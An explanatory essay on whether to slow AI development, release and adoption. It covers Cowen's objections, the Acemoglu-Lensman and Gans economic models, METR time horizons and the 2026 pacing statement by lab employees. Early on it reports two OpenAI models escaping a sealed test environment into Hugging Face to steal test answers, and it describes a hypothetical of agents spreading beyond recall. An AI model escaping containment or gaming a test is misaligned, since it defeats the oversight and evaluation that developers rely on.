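# Whether to slow AI progress: learning from early adoption, rival nations and the risks of regulation

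## What slowing AI means, and the three objections to it

Slowing AI means deliberately holding back its development, release or use so that people have more time to find its harms and guard against them. Academics and AI sceptics led the early campaigns, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and by the summer of 2026 co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies had joined in. Opponents object that people learn about a technology by using it, that rival nations may not slow down, and that a regulator may make AI more dangerous. The strength of each objection depends on what someone proposes to slow.

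### Development, release and adoption

Capability development means training and improving stronger AI models, whether or not anyone outside the developer uses them. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. Release means that a developer gives outsiders access to a model. Adoption is the spread of an existing model's use across firms, sectors and people.

Events in 2026 showed the difference between slowing development and slowing release. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, which is a halt in capability development. The US government had been slowing release. Nolan (2026), in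 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how officials' concerns led OpenAI to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer the model in restricted tiers. Slowing adoption would take a different kind of rule, such as one that kept hospitals from using an existing model for diagnosis until trials had finished.

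Slower release may not be enough, because a model can do damage before it is released. The more capable of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach was a research system that OpenAI had never released, and it still did damage outside the company.

Proposals also differ in how far they would go. Pacing means deliberately keeping capability development below full speed, and a pause is the extreme case, in which development stops. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favored pacing in 2026. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he doubted that any lab could go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His reason was that no lab had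 sufficiently solved monitoring or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

Someone can favour pacing frontier AI development and still want fast adoption. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports preparing to pace frontier development but warns against interfering with the spread of AI into uses such as self-driving cars and drug discovery.

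### Hazard, irreversibility and open-weight models

Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month or year, if it has not happened already. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade, Axios reported. If the chance were exactly 10% and the hazard were constant, the yearly hazard *h* would satisfy (1 − *h*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.9, making it about 1.05%. The real hazard would probably not be constant, because it could rise as models grow stronger and fall as safeguards improve. A proposal to slow AI is in effect a bet that extra time will lower the hazard.

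Irreversibility is the chance that nobody can withdraw a use of AI once it proves harmful. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because customers reach the model through a service it controls. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched the opposite extreme, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Closing an account would not stop an agent like that. No such population of agents is known to exist, so the example illustrates the concept but doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

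An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People often loosely call such models open source. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Users can run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI cannot monitor this or recall the copies.

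### Cowen's list

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, put the three objections together in July 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a short post on the blog that Cowen co-founded. The occasion was a new economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which the best path for adopting a risky technology is gradual. Cowen welcomed the paper for laying out which assumptions a case for slowing might need, then listed three considerations that strengthen the case for going faster:

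1. Early adoption of a technology may help people learn, especially if they adopt it selectively.
2. There may be a rival nation, or several, with "less aligned" values and less reliable safety procedures.
3. A centralised regulator might make the technology more risky, for instance by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

Cowen gave each point a sentence or two and no evidence, so his list shows where an argument for slowing AI could fail, but not that it does. His wording also conflates two of the things that can be slowed. Acemoglu and Lensman model *adoption*, while Cowen writes of slowing "the progress of AI", which most readers would take to mean capability development. An argument about one needs further support before it can be applied to the other.

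The objection about learning from early adoption applies mainly to slowing adoption and release. Hospitals and banks learn nothing about how a stronger model would fail in their work while a company trains it privately, and during a pause in training they could keep learning from the models they already have. The objection has some force against a pause if stronger models fail in new ways, because nobody can learn about those failures until the models exist.

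The main worry about rivals is capability development. A country that slows could lose its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Cowen's sentence contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. A hostile but careful rival might misuse a powerful system that works as its builders intended, while a friendly but careless one might cause an accident that harms everyone, including itself.

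The regulator objection can apply to all three, depending on what a rule covers. If a government puts strict conditions on models that companies offer as a service, some users may switch to open-weight models, which no company oversees. This movement from places a rule covers to places it doesn't is called displacement. Cowen claims that it might happen, and how much would occur is an empirical question.

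Cowen closed by asking the economists who would build on the paper to "endogenize" the risk of serious damage from AI in a decentralised system, which Cowen called a key goal. This means having the model derive the risk from the choices people make instead of taking it as given. If each use of AI carries a fixed risk, less use always means less risk, but if the risk depends on who builds the systems, how closely they watch them and how rivals and users respond to rules, the same rule could raise or lower it. All three items on the list are examples of such responses. Cowen did not expect the 2023 paper to have met the request.

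### Why the question is live in December 2026

AI progress has sped up on the most widely cited measure, the time horizon tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

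*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure that March. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. By 2026 it was doubling every four months on METR's plot, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR on 20 November with tasks that take people far longer, and found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

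A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. On this measure, halving the present speed of progress would roughly restore the older trend, and a six-month pause would delay about a threefold gain.

The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found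 that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is whether METR's trend applies to real work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with answers that a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. So although the trend is good evidence that models are improving fast at checkable technical tasks, it doesn't reliably show how much of a researcher's job they can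 take over.

That job matters because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

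The prospect of this speed-up led employees of the leading AI companies to publish a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together.

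*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list saved on the first day, with 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. When Mowshowitz wrote about it a day later, there were 1,224. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz also reproduces Andrew Trask's calculation, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are far too small to represent the industry's view, and the signers' seniority is more significant than their number.

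The signers disagree about whether slowing will be needed and how far it should go. Ball was unsure whether or when it would be necessary, while Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the text too soft and wanted it to include an option to stop. Endorsing the statement also commits a company to little. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

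Others have since gone further. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. The Trump administration has leaned against slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't, which is Cowen's second objection. Cowen had made a similar argument in March 2026 in his Free Press essay "How to Lose the AI Arms Race".

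Cowen has also questioned whether slowing AI is possible at all. In another essay for The Free Press, from summer 2026, he says a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, and his answer was "Not much." He argues that AI has already cleared many major hurdles, and that politics and the economy will affect its exact speed less than the logic of the technology does. He thinks even a financial crash would not end the advance. Some AI companies might go bankrupt, but the foundation they built on would remain, much as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst and builders kept building homes after the housing bubble.

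The historical cases support a narrower claim than the answer makes. They show that a useful technology can outlive its investors' losses, not that it can survive a deliberate limit enforced by governments. Governments and companies did slow particular models in 2026, as with the suspension of Fable 5 and OpenAI's training pause, but nobody has yet slowed the whole frontier at once. "Pacing the Frontier" agrees with Cowen that the tools to do that do not exist, so their positions are closer than they look.

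Choosing a pace for AI, or judging a proposal to slow it, requires answering five questions in order. What does the case for slowing assume? Will the harms show up in tests, or only once people use the systems? How far behind is the rival nation, and does its presence justify going faster? Where would development and use move if a rule restricted them? Given those answers, how fast should development, release and adoption each go?

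## The case for slow adoption that the objections answer

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), the paper that prompted Cowen's list, uses a mathematical model to study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Lensman were both at MIT when they wrote it. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster. This result depends on some uses being impossible to withdraw and on society learning about the danger while it waits. It doesn't require people to dislike risk.

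### Sectors, damages and irreversibility

The model economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. Both technologies improve over time, but the new one improves faster. It may also turn out to have many harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a disaster, and their examples are disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster will happen.

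If a disaster comes, every sector that is stuck with the new technology suffers damages year after year. The damages are proportional to how capable the technology has become, on the reasoning that a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. Sectors that can return to the old technology at once escape the damages. The paper's example of a use that may be hard to reverse is ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might stay even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

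In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an imaginary social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses a technology for each sector. The planner is risk neutral, so a 50% chance of losing two units of output is as bad as losing one unit for certain. The model uses nine quantities, and Acemoglu and Lensman give example values for them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
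| *ρ* | Discount rate: how fast the value of future output shrinks per year of delay | 4% |
| *g*<sub>O</sub> | Yearly growth of the old technology's quality | 2% |
| *g*<sub>N</sub> | Yearly growth of the new technology's quality | 2.6% or 3.8% |
| *q* | Quality gap: the logarithm of new quality divided by old quality | 0 at the start |
| *α* | How well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
| *μ* | Belief that a disaster is coming, if none has come yet | 20% at the start |
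| *λ* | Arrival rate of a disaster, if one is coming | 0.05 a year, an average wait of 20 years |
| *η* | Irreversibility: the chance that a sector using the new technology is stuck with it | 0.5 |
| *δ* | A stuck sector's yearly damages, as a multiple of the new technology's quality | 1 to 5, spread evenly across sectors |

Because *α* is 1 in the example, a sector's damages are simply one to five times what it produces with the new technology.

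### How the planner learns and decides

Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The belief falls at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is that nothing has happened. Starting from 20%, the belief drops to 13% after ten years, 8.4% after twenty, 5.3% after thirty and 3.3% after forty. The hazard, *μ* times *λ*, starts at 1% a year and falls to about 0.16% by year 40.

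The planner compares the extra output a sector would gain this year with the loss it risks. Writing *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> for the qualities of the two technologies, a sector should use the new one if

*αQ*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, *μλη* is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, because the sector permanently gives up the old technology's output and gets the new technology's output minus its damages. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* turns a yearly amount that grows forever into a present value.

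In the example's middle sector, damages are three times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, it produces about 20% more than the old one in year 30. Being stuck would cost 221 times the old technology's yearly output, and the chance of that happening that year is 0.13%. The expected loss is therefore about 29% of a year's output, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. By year 40 the gain has risen to 27% and the expected loss has fallen to 19%, so the sector should already have switched. The gain and the expected loss are equal at about year 35.

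Solving the condition for *δ* gives a damage threshold, *L*. A sector should adopt once its own damages are below

*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) × [(*α* − *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>)/(*μλη*) − *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>)].

The threshold, *L*, rises as a disaster comes to seem less likely and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so the least dangerous sectors adopt first. In the example, damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so the share of sectors that should have adopted is (*L* − 1)/4.

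### What the example shows

With the new technology growing at 2.6%, no sector should adopt it until about year 18. The threshold is 1.13 in year 20, 2.16 in year 30 and 4.10 in year 40, so the planner would have 3%, 29% and 78% of sectors using the technology in those years. Adoption is complete in about year 43. The same formula gives the other figures below. The two columns for firms assume, as in the paper's illustration, that companies ignore part of the damage they cause.

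| Year | Planner, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% | 92% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because expected damages are proportional to the probability the planner assigns to a disaster. When that probability halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice the potential damages. This acceleration depends on sectors differing in how much harm the technology could do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024, *Online Appendix*) find that if sectors differ instead in how much they gain from the technology, learning tends to make adoption slow over time.

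The dates are much less well supported than the mechanism. The two growth rates come from a 2023 McKinsey report, which forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to US growth up to 2040. Acemoglu and Lensman took the bottom of that range and a point near the middle. They could not have used the top, because the new technology would then grow at 5.6%, above the 4% discount rate, and the value of future output would be infinite. The 20% belief is double the roughly 10% chance of existential risk that AI experts gave in a survey, to allow for lesser harms. But half the sectors in the model can switch back after a disaster, which would be impossible after extinction. The range of damages and the irreversibility of 0.5 are assumptions.

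Changing one of these numbers moves the dates a lot. If the starting belief is 10% instead of 20%, full adoption comes in about year 32 instead of year 43. If only one sector in ten would be stuck instead of one in two, it comes in about year 22. Part of the delay comes from the small quality gap between the two technologies rather than from danger. They start out equally good, and after 18 years of 2.6% growth the new one is still only 11% better, so there is little to lose by waiting. If AI already offers large gains in a sector, the calculation should start from a bigger gap, which would bring adoption forward. The example uses numbers from 2023 and 2024 to illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together, not to forecast when hospitals or banks should adopt AI.

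### Why a better technology can call for more patience

When the new technology grows at 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes until about year 59. Acemoglu and Lensman round the two adoption dates to about 40 years and almost 60. Adoption takes longer because faster growth raises the potential loss more than the gain. In the middle sector in year 35, the faster-growing technology would raise output by 88%, compared with 23% for the slower one, so the gain is nearly four times as large. But the loss from being stuck would be about 1,930 times the old technology's yearly output instead of 226 times, more than eight times as much.

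The cost grows so quickly because damages grow with the technology, and the planner adds them up over the whole future. At a 4% discount rate, the total is 71 times the current yearly loss if losses grow at 2.6% a year, and 500 times if they grow at 3.8%. By the same arithmetic, when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a few years' delay gives up only a small part of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the planner puts off almost all adoption.

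Faster growth slows only the later stages of adoption. At 3.8% growth, the first sectors adopt the technology in about year 9, half the time it takes at 2.6%, because it surpasses the old technology sooner. The two adoption paths cross at about year 22, and after that adoption is slower at the higher growth rate.

The result also requires large damages. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their Proposition 4 that it reverses when a sector's damages are smaller than its output with the new technology. Such a sector's net output stays positive even if it gets stuck with the technology, and grows as the technology improves. Faster growth therefore reduces the loss from getting stuck, so the sector should adopt sooner. Gradual adoption can still be best, because the planner may want to avoid a temporary loss while the new technology's net output is below the old one's. If nobody knows whether damages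 will be large or small, any chance of large damages makes it best to wait longer, even when expected damages are small.

The case for slow adoption depends just as much on the assumption that damages grow with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman instead hold each sector's damages fixed, faster growth leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that many of the feared harms from AI grow with its capabilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation but less clear for a biased hiring tool, which might do less damage as it improves. So the model doesn't justify slowing the adoption of every use of AI just because AI is improving quickly.

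Acemoglu himself expects less from AI than the forecasts behind the example predict. In a July 2026 interview with Cowen, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (Conversations with Tyler), he said he would raise his earlier estimates of AI's effect on productivity somewhat, but not radically. He still doubted that AI would be the game-changer McKinsey expects. In his own model, a smaller effect on productivity would be a reason to finish adoption sooner where damages are large.

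### Why firms adopt too fast, and what a regulator can correct

Firms make the same comparison as the planner but count only the damages that fall on them. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Because the platform counts a smaller loss than the planner does, it adopts AI earlier than it should.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that a firm takes into account only the square root of the damage it does. If its sector would suffer damages of four times output, the firm counts them as two times output. With 2.6% growth, it adopts in about year 29, while the planner would wait until about year 40. Across the economy, firms finish adopting shortly after year 30 in the slower-growth case, about 12 years too early, and shortly after year 40 in the faster-growth case, about 18 years too early.

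A tax on using the new technology before any disaster can close this gap. The right tax for a sector is

*τ* = *μλη* × (*δ* − *γ*)/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) × *Q*<sub>N</sub>,

where *γ* is the part of the damages that the firm already counts. The tax charges the firm for the expected harm it would otherwise ignore. For the sector with damages of four that firms count as two, it comes to 47% of output in year 10 and 19% in year 30. Even the lower rate is more than the whole gain from switching in year 30, so the firm waits. The tax eventually fades to zero if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows, that is, if *λ* is greater than *g*<sub>N</sub>. Both growth rates in the example meet that condition.

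Setting a separate tax for each sector takes detailed knowledge of the damages in each one. A single tax for all sectors takes less, and it can work perfectly if the sectors that do the most harm to society are also the ones where firms themselves lose most, because it then only has to delay everyone by the right amount. But a single tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt. If firms lose least in the most dangerous sectors, it holds back the safe sectors longest. In the extreme case where ranking sectors by harm to society gives the exact reverse of ranking them by firms' losses, Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best single tax keeps every sector from adopting until a certain date and then lets them all adopt at once.

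A regulatory sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Here the term means a rule with two settings, not a supervised trial as it usually does. Sectors with damages below a chosen limit can use the technology freely, and sectors above it must wait until a chosen date. Lowering the limit holds back more of the sectors that should wait, but it also gives up the benefits of some fairly safe uses. A later date prevents more premature adoption by dangerous sectors, but it also holds back any that should by then be adopting.

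Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always does better than leaving firms alone, as long as firms ignore some of the damage in every sector. But a given sandbox may not help. Even the best one generally falls short of the planner's path, because firms below the limit still ignore part of the harm they might do, and firms above it do so again once the waiting period ends. Combining a sandbox with a tax improves on either alone, since the tax can slow firms that the sandbox doesn't restrict.

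Both tools require the regulator to have some idea of which uses could do the most harm. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable and point to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which set stricter rules for uses it classed as high risk, such as running critical infrastructure. They add that the rules should change as AI becomes more capable and people learn more about the risks. Neither tool limits the training of stronger models.

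### How much risk is worth taking for growth

The answer also depends on how people value extra income when the danger is extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. Both numbers are invented for illustration. People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and that ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion:

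- With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the ratio rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before people should stop. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, extra income loses its value much faster. People should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%.

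The difference arises because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1, no matter how much people consume. At a coefficient of 2, Jones finds that a one-time extinction risk above about 7% isn't worth taking even for unlimited wealth. Longer lives aren't subject to the same ceiling, so if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from about 5% to 29%. If each year of use carried a 2% risk instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all under any of the utility functions in the example, including the logarithmic one.

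Jones treats the risk as known, so nobody in his model gains by waiting to learn about it. He notes that investment in safety might lower the risk and make delay worthwhile. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out diminishing returns to income and say later work should add risk aversion. People who agree on every probability in this debate could therefore still disagree about how fast to go.

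### The assumptions that Cowen's objections attack

The most important assumption is that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology. In the 2.6% case, nobody uses it for the first 18 years, yet the estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20% to 9%. A planner who can learn that much without taking any risk has an excellent reason to wait. If the planner learned nothing by waiting and the estimate stayed at 20%, then under the formula no sector would adopt until about year 37, and the most dangerous 30% would never adopt. The planner would then need another way to learn.

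Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in wide use. They acknowledged its limits in their working paper of July 2023, the version Cowen read: "In practice, early adoption may increase risks or may facilitate learning." Both that version and the published one suggest that this may justify experiments in a few sectors, which is close to Cowen's first objection, since he also favours selective adoption. But early use could bring a disaster closer as well as reveal it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) class the model as one of learning by waiting, in contrast to models of learning by doing such as Joshua Gans's.

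The model also has no rival countries, only one economy with one planner, and the only loss from waiting is forgone output. The new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a country never loses its lead by adopting slowly. Damages fall only on sectors that use the technology, so a country could protect itself completely by not adopting it. The first conclusion would fail if a foreign competitor used the delay to catch up, and the second would fail if an AI system deployed in one country could attack hospitals in another. A later model of pacing, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), represents a rival as a fixed limit on how long development can be delayed.

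Finally, regulation in the model can change who adopts and when, but not the chance of a disaster. Firms comply by paying the tax or waiting. They never respond to a ban by downloading an open-weight model or moving abroad. Acemoglu and Lensman leave the effects of market structure and other regulation on misuse to future work, and note that if rules could prevent misuse, faster adoption might become the better choice. Cowen's third objection is that rules might do the reverse. If a restriction moved users from hosted models to downloaded copies that nobody can recall, it would raise *η*, the irreversibility that makes caution worthwhile.

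## Will harms show up in tests or only in use?

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns about the danger by waiting. Cowen's first objection, in his Marginal Revolution post, is that people may learn more by using a technology early. Sam Altman holds a strong form of this view. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), he called the risks of AI real but thought "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

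Learning by doing means discovering harms only through real use, so more use brings more knowledge. Lab learning means discovering them through testing and time, without wide use. If harms appear only in use, delaying adoption postpones the knowledge as well as the benefits, but if tests can reveal them, early adoption takes a risk that testing could have avoided.

### Gans's model of learning by doing

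In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, set out to show how much the advice to delay adoption depends on learning about harms in the lab. His model has two periods. In the first, a social planner chooses *x*, the share of possible AI uses to adopt. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. If AI turns out to be harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so a planner who knew about the harm would not adopt. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability *μ* and values the second period at *δ* times the first.

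Adoption is also the planner's only source of information. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability *x*. With 30% adoption there is a 30% chance of noticing, and with full adoption the planner is certain to notice. If no harm comes to light, the planner's estimate falls to

*μ*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *μx*).

A planner who starts at 20%, adopts half the possible uses and sees nothing wrong ends up at 11%.

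Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit *b* is 1, the damage *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt everything if *μ* were below *b*/*d*, or 25%, and nothing if it were higher.

### When people can withdraw a harmful use

If use is reversible, learning makes the planner bolder. Full adoption in the first period brings *b* − *μd* on average. By the second period the planner knows the truth, keeps AI if it is safe and drops it if it is harmful, so the second period is worth (1 − *μ*)*b*. Full adoption pays if

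*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* ≥ 0, which means *μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*).

In the example, the threshold is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. At a prior of 30%, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so the information is worth the early loss. At 40%, the expected first-period loss of 0.6 is larger than the second-period gain of 0.54. The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints the threshold with a minus sign in the denominator, which would put it at 61%, but the condition in the paper's proof gives a plus sign.

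In this model, a small trial doesn't help a pessimistic planner. At a prior of 30%, even a clean record from adopting less than 22% of uses would leave the estimate above 25%, which is too high for the planner to go on. The best choice is to adopt either all uses or none.

The example also gives the two periods about equal weight, which understates the value of a short trial before a long period of use. If the second period counted ten times as much as the first, the same formula would give a threshold of 79%.

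### When nobody can withdraw it

If use is irreversible, the planner has to keep whatever share it adopted in the first period, even after discovering harm. It can still hold back the rest. Full adoption is then best only up to a prior of *b*/[(1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*], or about 15%. Above that, the best share is

*x* = [*b* − *μd* + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)]/[2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)],

which comes to 69% at a prior of 20%. This partial adoption is worth 0.43 to the planner, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting. Adopting more makes it likelier that the planner will discover a harm in time to protect the uses it has held back, but leaves fewer uses to protect.

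As the prior rises, the best adoption share falls to 50% at a prior of 25% and 41% at about 28.6%. At that point partial adoption is worth no more than never adopting, so the best share drops straight to zero. The draft's printed formulas give 94% adoption at a prior of 20% and an upper cut-off of 33%, but its own equation for the planner's payoff gives 69% and 28.6%, the figures used here. The published version, Gans (2025), has the same title and reaches the same general conclusions.

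| Prior that AI is harmful | Adoption if nobody can learn | Learning by doing, reversible use | Learning by doing, irreversible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When use is irreversible, the chance to learn therefore makes optimists adopt less and pessimists adopt more. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt everything if there were nothing to learn, but holds some uses back when early use might reveal a harm. A planner who puts it at 27% would adopt nothing without learning, but adopts almost half of the uses when there is a chance of learning that they are harmless. A longer future makes the pessimist only slightly more willing to adopt, because it also prolongs any harm. If the second period counted ten times as much, the upper cut-off would rise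 only from 28.6% to about 30%.

### What changes if a lab can find the harm

Gans represents lab learning by a fixed chance, *λ*, that a lab discovers the harm during the first period if there is one. Adoption has no effect on *λ*. Gans then compares the planner's first-period adoption with what it would be if learning were impossible:

| | Reversible use | Irreversible use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
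| Lab learning | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

When learning comes from lab tests and use is reversible, the planner has no reason to change its pace. It adopts now if the expected benefit is positive, and withdraws if the lab finds a problem. When use is irreversible, an optimist has a reason to wait for the lab's results. This case is the closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's, and the only one of the four in which learning can slow adoption but never speed it up.

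How good a lab must be to justify waiting for its results depends on whether use is reversible. At a prior of 20%, if use is reversible, waiting for even a perfect lab can't beat adopting everything at once. If use is irreversible, waiting beats the best partial rollout once the lab can catch about 47% of harmful systems, so even a fairly unreliable test can justify a delay.

A clean test result also has to be informative enough to change the decision. If the prior probability of harm is 40%, a lab would need to catch at least half of harmful systems for a clean result to lower that probability to 25%, the level at which adoption becomes worthwhile.

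Gans doubts that lab tests can find many of the harms that worry people. Such tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the lab, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test might show that a chatbot makes it easier for students to cheat, but not how teaching and motivation would change once every school had one. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, also lists the costs of misinformation and the replacement of workers as hard to assess without real deployment.

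That division is plausible, but Gans supports it with examples and doesn't measure how often tests miss a harm. It also leaves out many of the dangers behind proposals to pace frontier development. A model's ability to break into computer systems, for example, depends mostly on the model, and researchers can measure it before release. But the Hugging Face breach began in a cybersecurity test, so learning in the lab isn't always as safe as the theory assumes.

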